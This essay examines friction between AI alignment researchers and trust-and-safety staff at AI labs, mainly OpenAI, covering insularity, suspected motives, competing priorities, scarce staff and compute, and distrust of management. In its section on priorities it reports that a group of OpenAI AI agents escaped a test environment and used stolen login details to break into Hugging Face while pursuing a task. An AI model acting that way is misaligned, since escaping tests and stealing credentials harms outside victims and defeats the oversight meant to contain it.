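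The usual defence of insularity is that it saves time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likened to three years in other fields. Peer review is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because overworked reviewers increasingly leave the reviewing to ChatGPT. Alex Altair likewise prefers to hire people he knows because it saves time.

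Trust among acquaintances saves time, but partly by skipping checks that might have caught a mistake. Transformer makes this criticism even though its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the field. That makes the criticism more credible, although the funding may also have softened it.

Real users have tested some alignment research, so the claim that they never have is too broad. Hao lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, among the OpenAI techniques that began as safety projects. It helped turn a raw language model into ChatGPT, and users have been finding the technique's faults ever since. The criticism is fairer for research on systems that don't exist yet, because today's users can't test them.

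### Doubts about motive

Some alignment researchers may suspect that trust-and-safety staff are there to protect the brand. Denyer Willis reached a similar conclusion about platforms. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. He said most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, and researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to pass review.

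But the reviewers he described weren't trust-and-safety staff. A researcher with a blocked paper may not care which department "policy" refers to, and could blame the people who write rules for users for a decision the press office made. Some of the review may also have had a better purpose than he acknowledged, such as keeping useful details from competitors.

Trust-and-safety work can embarrass a company as well as protect it. In 2024 OpenAI published its first account of how covert influence operations had used its products. A company that cared only about its image could have kept quiet. But Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found little in the account to report, and disclosing little harm is fairly good publicity. The publication alone isn't enough to establish whether OpenAI's investigators were working to protect users or the brand.

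Alignment researchers, in turn, face the suspicion that their alarm serves their own group. Naomi Saphra told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of the field as they would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Hao writes, more harshly, that effective altruists in Silicon Valley mostly worked, lived and socialised with one another, and that newcomers quickly absorbed a wider set of dogmas. A colleague from outside this circle might reasonably wonder whether a warning about a model comes from an experiment or from the group's shared beliefs.

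The label "effective altruist" has become less useful for telling who belongs to the movement. After the crypto exchange FTX and its founder's charitable fund collapsed in November 2022, many people in the technology industry stopped calling themselves effective altruists. Hao thinks the movement's networks, values and vocabulary survived. If she is right, a trust-and-safety analyst can't learn much about a colleague's connections by asking whether he is an effective altruist, and may suspect people who have no ties to the movement.

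Transformer also describes a commercial motive, which it calls "safety-washing". Company leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic, then reassure the public that they are the responsible people to build it first. An analyst who can't get enough reviewers for her queue might suspect that the alignment team is funded because its warnings make the company look both powerful and careful.

This is a better argument against executives than against researchers. Transformer's sources generally thought that people in the field handled conflicts of interest in good faith. "Lessons from a Chimp", which makes the ape-language comparison, also accepts that most researchers in the field are sincerely worried. It argues that the worry itself biases the results, so the remedy is a sceptical reviewer rather than proof of sincerity.

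Some researchers have also attacked the companies they supposedly advertise. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Lawfare reported. That would be odd if he had wanted to make OpenAI look careful. His resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right about the danger.

### Doubts about priorities

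Members of the two groups can respect each other's skill and honesty and still think the other group is wasting its time. An alignment researcher might say that a trust-and-safety team will never run out of incidents, so if it always takes the most urgent case next, it may never address a danger that has not yet produced a case. Mowshowitz implies a similar ranking when he calls some safety work "mundane", although he was writing about tests of a model, not the people who review accounts.

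Trust-and-safety staff don't usually choose when incidents arrive, and being busy with current ones doesn't mean they have never thought about future ones. Massachi gives the example of the launch of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, when someone had to stop it from showing penises that same day. He adds that the people doing this work also discuss how to keep the smiling mask on the "shoggoth", a horror-fiction monster that AI researchers use as a joke about what might lie beneath a chatbot's manners.

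The opposite charge, that alignment researchers neglect real harm in favour of speculation, has come mostly from AI ethics. According to the summary of Hao's book, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru saw OpenAI's launch as mostly white men receiving a great deal of money to protect humanity from hypothetical harms while AI was already hurting marginalised people. Hao told Hendrix she had a related worry about the US government's executive order on AI. She supported its provisions on discrimination and testing but thought officials had "stapled" intense concerns about existential risk onto them.

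Part of this argument also applies to the labs, because a company's leaders have limited attention and any time they spend on an imagined takeover is unavailable for fraud. But AI ethics researchers often study harms such as biased lending and policing, which rarely appear in an enforcement queue, and many of them blame the companies. Trust-and-safety staff work for those companies and enforce their rules, so it would be a mistake to treat them as the ethics side of the quarrel.

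The reasoning behind some of the alignment field's priorities can also make outsiders suspicious. Effective altruists often compare causes by expected value, which multiplies the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. Hao describes a 2013 paper in which William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, argued that a graduate could do 40 times as much good by getting rich and donating as by working for a charity. He assumed that the donations would pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective, and that half of the good the graduate could have done in person would have happened anyway:

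2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40

Hao calls the numbers arbitrary. If the donations paid for one worker at a charity three times as effective, the answer would be 1 × 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6. The graduate should still get rich, but the case is much weaker, and a few more changes could reverse the conclusion. An analyst used to counting real cases has good reason to distrust a plan based on guesses like these, especially when one of them is the probability of extinction.

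But a lab that ignores a danger is guessing too, because it treats the probability as close to zero. Trust-and-safety staff also have to guess how likely a new kind of abuse is before they have seen any, but they have the advantage that they can usually correct their guess using the next month's cases.

A few years ago, it was easier to dismiss alignment researchers' concerns as speculative. In 2024 Platformer called the AI safety argument "a bit tedious" because chatbots' failures had been more funny than terrifying, though it allowed that a warning can sometimes prevent the problem it describes. Then in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had got out of a test environment and used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents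 were looking for information they needed for a task.

The incident is much closer to what alignment researchers had feared than to ordinary misuse. It shows that AI systems can break out of real tests, though it doesn't settle how likely extinction is. It also involved stolen credentials and a victim outside the company, which fraud and abuse investigators know a lot about, so a lab that gave the whole case to one group would probably miss something.

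### Attacked as one group

People outside the labs sometimes treat alignment and trust and safety as a single enterprise. Foundation for Freedom Online, an advocacy group that opposes content moderation, argues in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) that AI safety resembles the early growth of what it calls the censorship industry. It claims that in both cases supposedly neutral experts use government ties, friendly companies and alarming press coverage to gain control over a technology.

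Its main example is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021, when Facebook's Oversight Board was considering Donald Trump's account, Ovadya sent it alternatives to simply restoring or banning the account. They included delaying posts by seven days and making people answer comprehension questions before they could read posts that broke the rules. In 2023 OpenAI appointed him to a committee advising on applications for ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI.

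Ovadya took an interest first in how platforms should govern speech and then in how AI companies should, but advising on grants is neither enforcement work nor alignment research. Willner and Ben Nimmo would have been better examples, since both came to OpenAI from platforms and dealt with harmful use in both jobs. Even they would support only half the argument, because alignment researchers mostly reach the labs by other routes.

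The Foundation also criticises METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, partly because METR's chief executive has advocated open borders. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and its chief executive's views on immigration have no obvious bearing on whether the agents stole credentials. Anyone who doubts METR's findings would do better to examine its evidence.

The article's more serious point is that whoever defines "safe" and "aligned" gains influence over what AI tools will say and who can use them. Transformer, which is much more sympathetic to AI safety, raises a related concern about independence, noting that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading labs. Labs and evaluators could answer both critics by publishing their rules and tests in enough detail for people with different politics to check them.

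Attacks like this might unite the two groups, but they could also give alignment researchers a reason to keep their distance. The US visa restrictions that a court suspended in July listed content moderation and online safety but not alignment. A foreign alignment researcher might therefore want officials not to confuse the two jobs. A trust-and-safety colleague who heard him say he has nothing to do with moderation could easily be insulted.

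### Staff, computing power and launch dates

Colleagues can also fall out because they compete for the same resources, even if they came from the same MATS cohort. Suppose a lab plans to launch a model in ten days. The head of alignment wants a three-week delay to investigate an odd test result, and the head of trust and safety wants six more reviewers. The product manager pays for the reviewers and keeps the launch date. At the next meeting he tells everyone that "safety" got what it asked for. The alignment team thinks trust and safety betrayed it, although trust and safety never opposed the delay.

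At OpenAI, both groups seem to have been short of people. After ChatGPT's launch, managers pleaded for more staff because their teams were burning out. According to the summary of Hao's book, Altman resisted growing too fast because he feared bureaucracy, but the company soon grew quickly anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, later told Fortune (2024) that roughly 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 remained. He thought people were "individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products.

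That is a loss of nearly half. But Kokotajlo was counting how many of the original group had stayed, so the figure doesn't show how many replacements OpenAI hired. He had also lost trust in the company's leaders, which may have affected how he explained the departures. Still, both alignment and trust and safety were losing experienced people, which suggests that neither was gaining posts at the other's expense.

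The fight over computing power is also hard to blame on either group. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" to do its research. According to the summary of Hao's book, demand for ChatGPT took the chips from research teams. Trust-and-safety filters need some computing power too, but they aren't the competitor in either account.

Before OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in 2022, its Applied division, which built the products, argued that the company had to release them to real users to learn about harms and stay relevant. Safety staff replied that OpenAI's charter demanded more caution than an ordinary start-up would show. Mira Murati, one of the company's senior leaders, arranged a compromise in which OpenAI released DALL-E 2 with restrictions and called it a "low-key research preview".

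Applied could point to users and revenue, while safety staff often had to justify a delay with harms that had not happened, which would make almost anyone look speculative. If a delay prevents the harm, the people who asked for it have no evidence that it was needed. A trust-and-safety manager could argue for the same delay slightly more easily, using figures from the last launch, but she couldn't prove what the next one would do either.

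Suspicion caused mainly by people's backgrounds should continue in quiet months when nobody is competing over chips or launch dates, while suspicion caused mainly by competition should rise before a launch and fade afterwards. OpenAI's history fits competition and commercial pressure better. But that history covers one company in a few turbulent years, and much of it comes from people who were unhappy enough to leave or talk to reporters.

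### Distrust of management

Managers can also set colleagues against each other by promising them different things. The summary of Hao's book portrays Altman as often telling each faction what it needed to hear, assuring safety-minded staff that OpenAI should invest more in caution and encouraging product teams to keep moving. Each side could then believe it had his support and that the other was ignoring an agreement.

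Hao reports that many of the people she calls "Doomers" came to see Altman as a liar and manipulator. They felt he had taken work they had begun for safety reasons, including research on how models improve with scale, and used it to speed up the race they feared. Their anger was at the chief executive, so a friendlier relationship with the enforcement team would have done little to reduce it.

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026 was a similar conflict. OpenAI said Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni thought OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

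Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

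Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a reasonable rule by sharing confidential material because he thinks an outside investigator needs it, and a company might enforce that rule more strictly against someone who has become inconvenient. OpenAI didn't give details of the violations, so readers can't tell from the ABC News report how serious they were. Neither side blamed trust-and-safety staff.

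The researchers feared that the dismissals, and OpenAI's statements about them, would make colleagues less willing to disagree openly. If they were right, the damage may extend beyond the alignment team. Trust-and-safety investigators also handle sensitive information and sometimes have to discuss it with the police or outside experts. Even an investigator who had never met Korbak might hesitate to tell an outsider that something had gone wrong.
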